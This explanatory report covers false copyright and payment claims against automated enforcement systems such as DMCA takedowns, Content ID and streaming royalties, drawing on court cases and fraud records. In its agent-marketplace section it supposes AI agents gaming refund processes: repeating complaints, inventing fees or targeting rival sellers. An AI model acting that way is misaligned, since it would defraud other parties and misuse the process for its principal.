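# False claims by automated systems against automated enforcement, and what they teach about marketplaces of AI agents

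## How automated claims, takedowns and agent marketplaces work

Online platforms use software to decide most complaints about what their users post and most requests for payment. For example, a record company uses a program to report that a YouTube video contains one of its songs, or a publisher's contractor sends Google a list of links to drop from search results. The platform's software then checks the request and acts on it, usually before a person has looked at it. This is called automated enforcement. Some people file false requests to collect other people's money or to get a rival's work taken down, and badly run software files them by accident. AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a person or firm, have begun to buy and sell for their owners. They will need similar systems for refunds and complaints, and much of the evidence on how these could fail comes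 from the older ones.

Each system has the same three roles. The claimant is the person, company or program that asks a platform to act against someone else or to pay the claimant. The target is the party whose content, money or account the claim is against. The enforcer, usually the platform itself, decides the claim and carries out the result. A false claim is any claim whose factual or legal basis is untrue, whether the claimant lied, was careless or made an honest mistake. The definition ignores intent because the enforcer can rarely see it and the target loses the same content or money either way.

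### Notice and takedown

The oldest of these systems is a legal procedure that Congress created in 1998 in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Its rules are now in section 512 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, which shields online services from money damages for their users' copyright infringement if they meet certain conditions. Lawyers call this shield a safe harbour. For a company that hosts users' files, the main condition is that it promptly removes material once a copyright owner sends a proper notice.

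A photographer who finds her picture on a stranger's blog can send a notice to the company that hosts the blog. She identifies the picture, gives the link and her contact details, states a good-faith belief that nobody authorised the use, and signs. She needs neither a lawyer nor a copyright registration to do this, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains, although she would need a registration to sue over a US work. The penalty of perjury applies only to her statement that she has authority to act for the owner, not to her belief that the blog infringes.

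The host must then remove the picture "expeditiously", though the statute sets no specific deadline, and tell the blogger. The blogger can do nothing or dispute the removal by sending a counter-notice, which requires more of him than the original notice required of the photographer. He must give his name, address and telephone number, accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, and declare under penalty of perjury that he believes in good faith the removal was a mistake. The host forwards the counter-notice to the photographer and puts the picture back 10 to 14 business days after receiving it, unless she first reports that she has sued.

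The host never has to work out who owns the picture. Even if a blogger has a perfect case, the picture stays down for at least two weeks after he objects. He can also lose his account because of notices, since a provider keeps its safe harbour only if it has a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

### Why removal is the safer choice

Platforms automate partly because of volume. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reported that Google Search handled over five billion removal requests in 2025, up from 250,000 a year fifteen years earlier. That is more than any legal department could read. Volume explains why software makes the decisions, but liability has more to do with whether it tends to remove material or leave it up.

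If a host leaves up material named in a doubtful notice and the notice was right, it may have to defend a lawsuit without its safe harbour. Courts can award $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). If the host removes the material and the notice was wrong, section 512(g)(1) of the U.S. Code frees it from liability to anyone for a good-faith removal, "regardless of whether the material or activity is ultimately determined to be infringing". For material that a subscriber stores with the host, this protection depends on telling the subscriber and honouring a counter-notice. That condition does not apply to search results, so a search engine can drop a link without telling the site's owner and still be protected.

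Suppose a video is worth $1 to its host, and losing a copyright case over it would mean paying the statutory minimum of $750 in damages. Ignoring legal fees, the host can expect to lose money by keeping the video up if the chance of losing a case is greater than about 1 in 750. The host can therefore do better by complying even when a notice is almost certainly wrong. The harm from a wrongful removal falls on the target of the notice, who has no part in the decision.

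Karaganis and Urban (2015), in *The Rise of the Robo Notice*, used interviews and surveys to study how online services responded when copyright owners began sending takedown notices by machine. The volume overwhelmed small legal teams. Some companies removed everything that a notice named. Others wrote software to pick out the riskier notices, most often those from individuals, for a person to read.

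The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) has since made it harder to hold internet access providers liable for their subscribers' infringement. Record companies had won a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an access provider, for continuing to serve subscribers after a monitoring firm sent it 163,148 infringement notices. The Court threw out the finding of liability. It held that a provider must have encouraged the infringement or sold a service tailored to it, and that knowing about the infringement is not enough. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed only with the result, argued that access providers now have little reason to comply with the 1998 act.

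It is unsettled how far the *Cox* ruling reaches. Cox sold connections and could not directly control what passed over them, whereas a video site stores the file and can delete it. The Court also left alone vicarious liability, a separate doctrine that covers companies that profit directly from infringement they could stop. The Congressional Research Service expects suits against online platforms in general to become harder. In Bloomberg Government's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, one copyright lawyer doubts that the ruling lets platforms ignore notices. European law pushes the large video sites towards filtering in any case, and *Cox* does not make a wrongful removal more expensive. The bias towards removal has probably weakened for access providers, but much less for hosts.

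### Content ID

In 2007, YouTube went further than the statute requires by launching Content ID, a system that matches uploads to reference files and then blocks them, tracks them or takes their revenue. At the time, the media company Viacom was suing YouTube for $1 billion, and record labels were threatening to sue too. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of Content ID and describes how it works.

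A record label supplies a song as a reference file, states which rights it owns in which countries, and chooses in advance what should happen to any match. When someone later uploads a holiday video with the song playing in the background, the software reduces the soundtrack to an acoustic fingerprint and searches the reference files for the same recording. If it finds none, it compares melodies, which lets it catch cover versions. When it finds a match, it files a claim in the label's name and applies the label's policy. It does all of this, according to YouTube, before the video goes public. The software also checks older uploads, starting with recent and popular ones.

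A claimant on YouTube can block a video, which makes it unavailable; track it, which only collects its viewing figures; or monetise it, which runs ads and sends the money to the claimant, who sometimes shares it with the uploader. The policy can differ by country, and several claimants can hold claims on one video. Rights holders choose to monetise in over 90% of cases, so a typical false claim leaves the video up but redirects its ad income. However, according to YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims*, YouTube blocks short vertical videos of one to three minutes while any claim is active, whatever policy the claimant chose.

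An uploader who objects to a claim files a dispute, which the claimant reviews. YouTube's *Dispute a copyright claim*, a help page for uploaders, explains that the company "can't make ownership determinations" and does not know who has licensed what. The claimant has 30 days to release the claim, reinstate it, or file a formal removal request. If it does nothing, the claim lapses. After a reinstatement, the uploader may be able to appeal, which gives the claimant seven more days. To keep the claim at that point, the claimant must file a formal removal request, which returns the dispute to the section 512 process. The video comes down, the channel gets a copyright strike, and the uploader can file a counter-notice that forces the claimant to sue or give way. For a video under a blocking claim, YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim* describes an option to skip the initial dispute and go straight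 to the seven-day appeal.

If the claimant uses every day allowed, the full route takes 30 days, then seven, then at least ten business days, or about seven weeks before the video returns. YouTube holds the ad revenue during the dispute, so neither side can spend it. But the uploader faces more risk, because the claimant can switch to a removal request at any time during the dispute, and a valid request puts the strike on the uploader's channel. An uploader unsure of the law on fair use (the US rule that permits some unlicensed copying, such as for criticism or teaching) has to weigh the income from one video against the standing of the whole channel.

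Few claimants have direct access to this machinery. YouTube sorts copyright owners into tiers, and the YouTube figures for the end of 2023 show how steeply they narrow:

| Tool | Who can use it | What it does | Users with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal request form | Anyone with an account | Requests removal of particular videos | Billions |
| Copyright Match Tool | Channels in YouTube's revenue-sharing programme; anyone with a valid past removal request | Finds likely copies, which the owner then reviews | 3,100,335 |
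| Enterprise form | Content ID partners and a small group of other owners and anti-piracy firms | Handles removal requests in large volumes | 8,511 |
| Content ID | Owners and service providers whom YouTube approves | Claims matches automatically and can redirect revenue | 7,791 |

The smallest group, copyright owners with access to Content ID, accounts for more than 99% of copyright actions on YouTube. YouTube's *Qualify for Content ID* requires an owner to show exclusive rights and a need for the tool, and to sign an agreement. By 2025 the number with access had fallen to 7,626, of whom 4,454 used it, as Arnórsson and colleagues report. Everyone else goes through an intermediary. An independent musician typically signs up with a distributor or rights-management firm, which enters the songs into Content ID and takes a fee or a share of the revenue. This gives small artists access to the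 system, but the company YouTube vetted may have no information about who owns a song beyond what a customer typed into a form.

Content ID relies on the information claimants supply. YouTube's *Content eligible for Content ID* bars them from using public-domain works, openly licensed material or anything they license non-exclusively as a reference, and makes them responsible for avoiding wrong claims. YouTube can disable a reference or expel a partner afterwards. But it does not ask when a copyright expires, so a claim on an old composition can remain after the copyright expires until the claimant corrects the entry or an uploader disputes the match. A claim can therefore be false even when the matching software works perfectly. In one case YouTube describes, a news channel's reference file included NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover, and Content ID then made claims on other channels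 that had used the footage, including NASA's own.

### Advertising and streaming revenue

A request for payment has the same structure as a claim. When a website carries ads from a network such as Google AdSense, each recorded view or click counts as a claim that a real person was there, and the site's owner collects money based on that claim. The owner is the claimant, the network is the enforcer, and the target is the advertiser who pays.

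In music streaming, the targets are harder to see. Most services put a month's revenue into a pool and divide it by share of plays. Suppose the pool holds $1 million and listeners generate 100 million plays, so each play earns one cent. Someone who uses bots to add a million plays to their own tracks raises the total to 101 million and collects about $9,900. All of it comes from other artists, who each lose about 1% of that month's income and receive no notice to dispute.

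Since the victims seldom know enough to complain, the enforcer has to look for false claims itself. Ad networks and streaming services run software over their traffic records to find patterns that people rarely produce, such as one account playing the same few tracks around the clock. Both pay in arrears, so the software has time to check the traffic before the money goes out. If the software flags an account, the company can disregard the suspect traffic, withhold the balance or close the account.

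The platform then accuses the account holder, who until now was the claimant and must now appeal to the same company. Appeals are difficult because companies keep their detection methods secret to stop cheats from evading them, so honest customers can't see them either. Traffic records also don't reliably show who ordered the bots, so the software can punish bystanders as well as fraudsters.

### Agent marketplaces

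An agent marketplace is a market in which AI agents search, negotiate, buy, sell or complain on behalf of people or firms. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* is a simulated marketplace for research. In its experiments, agents for 100 customers looked for meals or home repairs among agents for 300 businesses. The customers' agents asked questions, received offers and paid through a central transaction system. The simulation did not include refunds, though Microsoft says researchers could add them.

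Suppose a marketplace of AI agents has automated its refund claims. A customer tells her agent to order lunch for twenty, including four vegan meals. A caterer's agent promises the meals and takes $300. When the food arrives, the customer says there is cheese in every box. Her agent files for a refund and attaches a photograph, which makes it the claimant and the caterer the target. The caterer's agent replies with a packing list that shows four vegan boxes. The enforcer, a program that the marketplace runs, has the photograph, the list and a log of the negotiation, but it cannot inspect the lunch. YouTube has much the same problem with ownership, because its data doesn't establish who owns a work. The marketplace therefore needs a default, and if its operators worry more about losing buyers than losing caterers, the default will be to refund.

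One danger is that agents may exploit the complaints process. A buyer's agent instructed to keep costs down might file the same complaint after every lunch because the photograph keeps getting the complaint accepted, even if nobody told the agent to lie. A seller's agent could likewise keep claiming invented cancellation fees, or file complaints against a competing caterer until the marketplace suspends that caterer.

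The other danger is a claim loop, in which automated parties keep responding to each other's actions without settling anything. This can happen even when every party is honest and follows its rules. The marketplace refunds the $300, which leaves the invoice unpaid. The caterer's agent has a standing instruction to collect unpaid invoices, so it bills the customer again. Her agent disputes the new charge, the marketplace opens a new case and refunds it, and the invoice is unpaid again. Section 512 stops this kind of exchange at the counter-notice, when the claimant has to go to court or let the material return. Two agents that can file at no cost have no such stopping point unless the marketplace provides one, for instance by refusing to reopen an order it has already ruled on.

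## Court records of false ownership claims

Content ID relies on a claimant's word about who owns a song. Between 2016 and 2021, Jose Teran and Webster Batista Fernandez exploited this to collect about $23.5 million in royalties on music they had no rights to. Both pleaded guilty, so the court file on their company, MediaMuv, includes one perpetrator's account of the fraud. Three civil lawsuits over false copyright notices involved other motives. One sender demanded ransoms, a pair of T-shirt sellers apparently wanted to remove their rivals from Google's search results, and a gamer was angry about a takedown of his own video.

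### MediaMuv

Batista described the scheme under oath in his *Plea Agreement* (2022) with the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona. In 2016 he noticed that nobody was collecting royalties on many of the recorded songs he found online. He uploaded copies to YouTube as mp3 files, claimed to own the songs, and began receiving payments. In early 2017 he and Teran, who ran a small recording studio in Phoenix, set up MediaMuv to do this in bulk.

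On 13 February 2017 Batista emailed YouTube from a Hotmail address and signed with another person's name. He wrote that MediaMuv owned over 50,000 songs and asked for access to YouTube's content management system, the software that large rights holders use to run their claims. YouTube granted it. This was the first point where a check should have stopped the two men, because YouTube requires applicants to show that they hold exclusive rights. *How Did Two Unknown Latin Music Operators Make $23 Million From YouTube*, a Billboard investigation (Robinson, 2022), reports that the catalogue they claimed included songs by Daddy Yankee and Julio Iglesias. If YouTube had picked ten titles at random and called the artists' offices, it would probably have found the fraud that week.

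In April 2017 the men also signed a contract with an intermediary, AdRev, a rights-management firm that already had access to Content ID. (Press reports, such as TorrentFreak's *‘Lead’ YouTube Content ID Scammer Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison*, describe AdRev as MediaMuv's only means of access, but Batista swore that MediaMuv also had direct access.) As TorrentFreak reported from the indictment, MediaMuv stated in the contract that it was the "writer, author, publisher, copyright holder and creator" of the whole library and promised that the library infringed nobody's rights. A two-man company that says it wrote 50,000 songs should have to provide documents to support that claim, even if the contract's wording may be standard. Firms like AdRev keep 10% to 25% of the royalties they collect, by Robinson's account, so they earn more by accepting a doubtful catalogue than by rejecting it.

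In early May, AdRev asked YouTube to confirm MediaMuv's songs in bulk, because entering tens of thousands of them one at a time was "too onerous". Manual entry would have been a partial safeguard, since the person typing the titles might have recognised a few.

Batista and Teran then hired between five and eight people, who used a search tool called Heartbeat to find Latin music on YouTube that was not yet earning money. The searchers downloaded each song they found, and Batista or Teran uploaded the copy through MediaMuv's account. The searchers earned a share of the royalties from their songs, which they labelled with invented record companies such as "J & C records" to keep track of what each person was owed. Once a song was uploaded as a reference file, Content ID made the claims automatically.

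Choosing unclaimed songs also helped hide the scheme. When two companies with access to the system claim the same song, the conflict is visible and someone can investigate. A false claim on an unclaimed song creates no such conflict. The real owner usually had no access to the system, so they couldn't see that someone else was collecting the royalties. Edgar Rueda, who managed the Mexican act Samuray, told Robinson that MediaMuv took about $65,000 of the act's royalties and that "we didn't even know there was money there".

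The sums varied, and one artist in the indictment was owed $132,702, but for most songs they were small. An even split of $23.5 million over 50,000 songs would be about $470 each, or roughly $100 a year. Few owners would hire a lawyer over that, even if they knew about it.

### Four years of complaints

Some uploaders noticed quickly, and in 2017 they began to complain on Google's support forums that MediaMuv was claiming their videos, including songs they had made themselves. One complaint drew more than 150 replies. In May of that year a manager at another rights firm, whom Robinson calls Gabriel, found MediaMuv claiming a song that belonged to one of his clients. He assumed it was a data error, because the system often confuses songs with the same title, but then he found more claims. He looked up the company and found a disconnected phone number and a Facebook page that was two days old.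 On 24 May he wrote to YouTube and asked it to investigate. YouTube thanked him and said it would help look into the matter, but the indictment came almost four and a half years later.

Gabriel later found what he describes as hundreds of wrong claims on his clients' music. Each time he reported some, AdRev blamed clerical mistakes and promised to correct the claims and repay the client. When he asked whether AdRev would make MediaMuv prove it owned its catalogue, AdRev replied that MediaMuv knew about its errors and would not repeat them. In March 2018, AdRev's president told him "we feel pretty comfortable", given the number of problems compared with the number of songs MediaMuv handled.

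The rate of complaints is a bad way to judge a claimant. Most of the owners couldn't see the claims, so a successful fraud would produce few complaints. A better test would have been how many of the challenged claims MediaMuv could support with documents. Treating every correction as a separate case also meant that MediaMuv gave back only the money for that song and kept the rest, even after its hundredth false claim.

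The ordinary dispute process did not help owners, because a dispute goes first to the claimant. When one owner objected, Teran replied that MediaMuv had contracts and "we can keep discussing this in front of a federal judge, thanks" (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, *Government's Sentencing Memorandum*, 2023). He was bluffing, but a musician with a few hundred dollars at stake was unlikely to test the threat in court.

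In July 2017 Batista or Teran forged three agreements between MediaMuv and companies that supposedly managed artists, and emailed them to YouTube and AdRev to keep the operation going. The two men also wrote emails in the names of nonexistent employees. Three contracts could hardly have covered 50,000 songs, and a phone call to any artist named in them might have exposed the forgery.

The payment details were another chance to catch the false claims. From 2017 to 2019, the pair gave AdRev four more names for the accounts to be paid, according to Robinson, and at one point the royalties went to an account called Loris Cleaning. Gabriel told her that clients normally change their bank details once or twice every few years.

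The Internal Revenue Service was investigating by August 2019, and Teran spoke to law enforcement that October. The royalties kept coming for another two years. A grand jury indicted both men on 16 November 2021, according to the IRS's *MediaMuv L.L.C. principal pleads guilty to stealing millions in music royalties* (2023). Two weeks later, another $285,344 arrived in an account Teran controlled. He opened an account at a different bank the same day and moved $191,450 into it. YouTube withheld further payments only after his arraignment.

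In June 2023 a federal judge sentenced Teran to 70 months in prison, and in August he sentenced Batista to 46 months. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution* reports that later that year the court ordered the two to repay $3,365,352.85, about a seventh of what they took. Roughly 800 artists had come forward, and prosecutors had struggled to reach the others because most victims lived outside the United States. As of Robinson's 2022 article, prosecutors had not charged AdRev or YouTube.

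### Ransom by copyright strike

Unlike MediaMuv, which needed its targets not to notice, Christopher Brady, a Minecraft player in Omaha, needed his to notice immediately. YouTube's *Complaint for Violation of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (2019) describes what he did.

In January 2019, Brady used false identities to send YouTube copyright notices against two Minecraft channels, one with about 10,000 subscribers and the other with more than 60,000. He named two videos on each channel, swore that he had made them, and attached links to other copies as proof. YouTube removed the videos and put copyright strikes on both channels. It generally closes an account at the third strike, so both channels were close to losing everything they had posted.

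Brady then wrote to the smaller channel's owner, again anonymously, in a message that began "We striked you." He offered to cancel both strikes for $150 by PayPal or $75 in bitcoin, and threatened to file a third if the owner didn't pay. He asked the larger channel for $300, or $200 in bitcoin. These sums are small compared with what a channel can be worth, and he may have kept them low so that paying would be much easier than fighting the strikes.

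A counter-notice is supposed to protect people who are falsely accused, but it also reveals their home address to the accuser. That summer Brady sent four more false notices against a Minecraft player he seems to have been arguing with on Twitter. The player filed a counter-notice on 4 July. On 10 July the player announced that he had been "swatted", meaning that somebody had made a fake emergency call to send armed police to his home. YouTube alleged that Brady had filed the notices to get the address and appeared to be behind the call. The case settled before any court could rule on these allegations.

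YouTube learned of the extortion only when the first two channel owners made it public. It then restored their videos and traced at least two dozen notices and fifteen online identities to Brady. In August 2019 it sued him under section 512(f), the part of the takedown law that lets people recover damages from anyone who knowingly sends a false notice. He settled in October. Tubefilter (2019) reported that he paid $25,000, which YouTube said it would give to a nonprofit, and signed an apology admitting to "dozens" of false notices. YouTube's *Stipulation for Entry of Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2019) bars him from sending YouTube false notices again or hiding his identity on any Google service.

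### Removing competitors from search results

Google's *Complaint* (2023) against Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien describes false notices on a much larger scale. Google believed the two men lived in Vietnam and had ties to websites that sold printed T-shirts. It alleged that over several years they used at least 65 Google accounts to send thousands of notices against more than 117,000 web pages, mostly those of other T-shirt sellers. It also suspected them of sending false notices against more than half a million other pages.

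The senders of the notices posed as Amazon, Elon Musk, Taylor Swift and the Philadelphia Eagles. Posing as Musk, they claimed the copyright in a shirt for pharmacy technicians. They sometimes entered "TESTTT" or "this is funny game" as the company name. Many of the notices still led to removals. Google uses software and human reviewers to confirm that a notice contains the elements the law requires, and it acknowledged in the complaint that a false notice with all of them "likely will trigger removal".

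Google also receives requests against more than 600 million pages a year. Even if every notice had come in a single year, the 117,000 pages would be about one in 5,000 of that year's total, so the volume alone would not have made the senders stand out.

But one retailer, which spends tens of millions of dollars a year on Google's search ads, faced a very large attack. Between August and December 2022, the defendants named more than 35,000 of its pages in takedown notices, and its traffic fell during the holiday season. By Google's estimate, the retailer and its sellers lost over $5 million in revenue before all the pages were back, and Google itself lost $2 million to $3 million. In November 2022, an account that Google links to Nguyen posted a YouTube video that taught viewers how to reach the top of the search results with fake takedown notices.

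Neither man responded to the lawsuit, and in September 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California entered a default judgment (*Google LLC v. Nguyen et al*, 2024). The judgment banned them from sending false notices and from opening new Google accounts. Google had sought damages in its complaint, but TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns* points out that the company asked for no money when it applied for the default judgment. Because nobody contested the case, no trial tested Google's account, including the estimates of loss.

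### Impersonating the rights holder

Bungie, the developer of the video game *Destiny 2*, encourages fans to post videos that use its footage and music, but sends takedown notices against videos that break its rules. Nicholas Minor, a YouTuber who called himself Lord Nazo, received one for a video that had been on his channel for eight years. He thought the notice was fake and could not get an explanation from YouTube, so he decided to send fake notices himself, purportedly to draw attention to how opaque the process was. *Order Granting Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024) bases this account largely on his own testimony.

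Minor set up email accounts in which he posed as a Bungie employee. According to GameDaily's *Bungie sues the man behind fake Destiny 2 DMCAs for $7.6 million*, he copied the address format that Bungie's real copyright agent used. He then sent YouTube 96 notices against *Destiny 2* videos, including some on Bungie's own channel, and YouTube removed the videos. A company has little reason to file a legal notice against its own videos when it could delete them, so a check that compared the supposed claimant with the channel's owner would have caught those notices.

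Fans blamed Bungie for the notices, which began in March 2022. Bungie sued that month, before it knew who had sent them. It subpoenaed account records from Google and matched email addresses that Minor had used elsewhere, including one on a site that had suffered a data breach. An old purchase linked an address to his full name, and Bungie named him in June.

Section 512(f) covers only people who know their notice is false, which plaintiffs can rarely prove, but Minor admitted that he knew. The court found him liable in March 2024, and that June he agreed to a judgment of $8.1 million, as reported in TorrentFreak's *$8.1m Damages Agreed By YouTuber & Bungie For 96 Bogus DMCA Notices*. The parties calculated the sum by multiplying 54 copyrighted works by $150,000. It is a poor measure of the harm he caused, and he may never pay most of it.

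### How the motives compare

| Case | What the claimant wanted | Known false claims | First to raise the alarm | From first known claim to legal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediaMuv | Royalties | Over 50,000 songs | Uploaders and a rival rights manager | 4 years 9 months from the email to YouTube |
| Brady | Ransoms; apparently also a target's address | At least 24 notices | The channel owners | 7 months |
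| Nguyen and Pham | Less competition in search results | Over 117,000 pages, with 500,000 more suspected | Google or the site owners | "Last few years", by Google's account |
| Minor | Attention for a grievance | 96 notices | *Destiny 2* fans and Bungie | Under a month |

The counts use different units. One MediaMuv song could produce claims on any number of videos, and one notice to Google could list many pages.

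The less a scheme depended on its target knowing about it, the longer it lasted. Brady had to tell his victims about his claims to collect a ransom, and Minor wanted an uproar. MediaMuv left the videos up and diverted income that many owners did not know existed. The T-shirt sellers fell in between because a shop can lose its place in search results without learning why. An enforcer that waits for complaints will therefore tend to catch the schemes that victims notice most easily, which were not the ones that took the most money in these cases.

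No filing describes an automated check as the first to flag the false claims. In three of the cases, outsiders flagged them first. In the fourth, Google wrote only that it "and/or the websites' owners" eventually worked out what was happening.

People, rather than software, seem to have made the false claims in all four cases. MediaMuv paid staff to find songs one at a time. Brady filled in YouTube's web form, and the senders in the Google case filled in Google's. Those senders may have used software to help with their thousands of notices, but Google did not allege it. Automation played a part afterwards, when the platforms acted on the claims. It had the greatest effect in the MediaMuv case, where one upload could earn money from strangers' videos for years. The need for human labour still limited each scheme. MediaMuv had to share its royalties with the staff who found the songs, and Brady,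 who used the web form, sent only a few dozen notices.

### Schemes that never reach court

Court records contain only the schemes that somebody caught and chose to pursue, and the people in these four were careless or greedy. Brady got into a public fight with people who had audiences. Someone linked to the T-shirt scheme advertised the method on YouTube. MediaMuv often claimed 100% of a song's royalties, whereas Robinson's industry sources told her that scammers commonly claim a fraction too small for anyone to notice. A fraudster who takes 5% of the royalties on a few thousand songs might never appear in a court record.

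Chance also affects whether false claims are discovered. Pirate Monitor, a company based in the Virgin Islands, sued YouTube in 2020, partly to get access to Content ID. YouTube then searched its records, which it might never have done without the lawsuit. It alleged that pirated films and the takedown notices against them had come from the same internet address, as described in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Class Action*. Pirate Monitor later dropped out of the case.

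The plaintiffs in the three civil cases were Google, its subsidiary YouTube, and a large game studio, not the channel owners and T-shirt shops that lost videos and sales. A person with $100 at stake is unlikely to sue. Honest mistakes are also missing from these records, because both fraud charges and section 512(f) require the claimant to have known that the claim was false. A label whose software wrongly claims a thousand videos may do as much damage as Minor did and never be taken to court.

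## Fake traffic and planted violations

The people in those four court cases lied to a platform about who owned a work or who was sending a notice. Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, instead faked an audience for songs he owned. Between 2017 and 2024, he took more than $8 million from streaming services by running software that played the songs around the clock. Other people use fake activity to harm a rival. They plant a violation, which means they create evidence of rule-breaking on the rival's account, and wait for the platform to punish the rival.

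### Michael Smith's bots

Smith used bots to take money from the royalty pool that streaming services share among artists. According to the indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), he bought email accounts in bulk and paid people in the United States and abroad to use them to register listener accounts under invented names. He then rented cloud computers, opened several listener accounts on each in separate browser tabs, and ran small programs that played his songs continuously.

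On 20 October 2017, Smith emailed himself the sums:

- 52 cloud accounts × 20 bots = 1,040 bots
- 1,040 bots × 636 plays a day = 661,440 plays a day
- 661,440 plays × half a cent = $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year

A bot that plays 636 songs a day starts a new one every two and a quarter minutes, day and night. At half a cent a play, it earns about $95 a month. Smith mostly bought family plans, which then cost about $15 a month for up to six people, or $2.50 each. A subscriber's fee is fixed, but the royalties from their plays grow with every play, so by Smith's figures a bot could earn 38 times what it cost. If each subscriber's fee went only to the artists that subscriber played, a bot could never earn more than its own fee.

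The harder problem was finding enough songs. If all 661,440 daily plays had gone to one song, it would have had about 20 million a month, which is a lot for an unknown song. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," Smith wrote in 2019. Spread over 10,000 songs, those plays come to 66 per song per day, and over 200,000 songs, about three. Many honest musicians get three plays a day, so a service that treated such songs as suspicious would have to investigate a large part of its catalogue.

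Smith's own catalogue was far too small for this. He tried using a music publicist's songs and then selling fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough material. In 2018 he began working with the chief executive of an AI music company, which later agreed to supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for $2,000 or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater. The files arrived named with random letters and numbers, so Smith gave them titles like "Zygotic Washstands" and credited them to artists like "Calorie Screams". MediaMuv had to pay people to find songs one at a time, whereas Smith's supplier could generate thousands a week.

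Spreading the plays across many songs didn't disguise the listeners, because an account that plays 636 obscure songs a day looks odd however many it chooses from. To hide that the accounts were linked, Smith routed them through different private networks so that they didn't all appear to operate from his home. He also told a company that issues employee debit cards that his invented listeners worked for him, so each family seemed to have its own card. Between 2020 and 2023 he put $1.3 million of his royalties into those cards.

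Smith's scheme kept growing. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023, about four times the rate in his 2017 email. At 636 plays per bot per day, that would take around 4,200 bots, which fits the indictment's statement that he had as many as 10,000 at certain points. In February 2024 he boasted of four billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or 0.3 cents a play, somewhat less than he had hoped for.

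In March 2018, a distributor (a firm that delivers musicians' songs to streaming services) flagged one of Smith's songs. That October it told him that several services had reported abuse and that it would pull his releases. "This is absolutely wrong and crazy!" he replied, and asked how to appeal. In March 2019, a streaming service concluded that he had faked plays. Smith demanded proof and complained that the service had given him no chance to defend himself. He was still collecting royalties in 2023, when he promised another distributor that he would not commit fraud. That spring the Mechanical Licensing Collective, a nonprofit that pays songwriters their streaming royalties, stopped his payments. His representatives insisted that he had written all the songs himself.

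Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. He agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64 (Curcio, 2026, *North Carolina Man Pleads Guilty in $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud Case*), although the indictment had alleged more than $10 million. On 6 October a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. Prosecutors had asked for closer to four years, according to Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*. Smith's lawyers asked for no prison time, arguing in part that the scheme had little effect on any artist or songwriter. That is probably true of each artist individually, which helps explain why the fraud could run for seven years, but it does not excuse the combined effect.

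### What Deezer finds

Deezer, a streaming service based in Paris, began using its own detector for AI-made music in January 2025. The detector has found a steep rise in uploads, according to VICE's *How Deezer Is Fighting Fraudulent Streams As AI Music Uploads Reach Millions* and Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*:

| Deezer's figures for | Fully AI-made tracks uploaded per day | Share of all uploads |
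|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | About 20,000 | 18% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | Nearly 75,000 | 44% |

These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of plays on Deezer. The company classified up to 85% of those plays as fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of plays across the whole catalogue.

Bots can play any music, and by Deezer's figures, most fraudulent plays go to tracks it doesn't class as AI-made. If AI-made tracks get 1% to 3% of all plays and 85% of those are fraudulent, then fraudulent plays of AI-made music are about 0.9% to 2.6% of all plays. Fraudulent plays of every kind are 8% of the total, so AI-made tracks get roughly a tenth to a third of them.

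These figures count the plays that Deezer's software flags as fake, so they leave out any fraud it misses and include any real listening it flags by mistake. They also cover only the plays, not who arranged them, so they don't show how often the musician ordered the bots.

The day after Smith's sentencing, the US government opened an inquiry into how common such fraud is. The US Copyright Office's *Music Streaming Fraud* lists several methods besides bot farms, including account hijacking, in which the fake plays come from a real customer's account. The first round of comments closed on 23 November 2026, and replies are due on 21 December.

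### Making the target look guilty

Smith had to keep his bots hidden from the streaming services. A saboteur wants the platform to find the bots and blame somebody else.

In *Pay Up, Or We'll Make Google Ban Your Ads* (2020), the security journalist Brian Krebs described an email to a reader who ran several websites and earned money from Google's AdSense adverts. The sender threatened to flood a site with bots that would repeatedly open its adverts unless the owner paid $5,000 in bitcoin. According to the email, the owner's income would rise briefly, then Google would detect the fake traffic, restrict his account and refund the advertisers. The owner suspected a bluff, but his AdSense reports showed a substantial increase in invalid traffic over the previous month.

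Google told Krebs that sabotage was "extremely rare in practice" and that it had ways of detecting it. It said it filters out most invalid traffic before advertisers or site owners are affected, and it urged owners to report extortionists through a form and not to deal with them. Filtering is a good defense against crude attacks. The claim about rarity is weaker, because a successful attack makes Google believe that the site's owner sent the bots, so Google would record it as fraud by the victim.

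Amazon sellers have used fake praise in the same way. *Prime and Punishment* (2018), a Verge investigation by Josh Dzieza, describes what happened to Zac Plansky, who sold rifle scopes on Amazon. One of his scopes, which usually got about one review a day, received 16 five-star reviews overnight. Some of them described a different scope. Plansky reported the reviews to Amazon, and most disappeared within days. Two weeks later, Amazon accused him of manipulating reviews, removed his listings and froze his money. It took him weeks to get his shop back.

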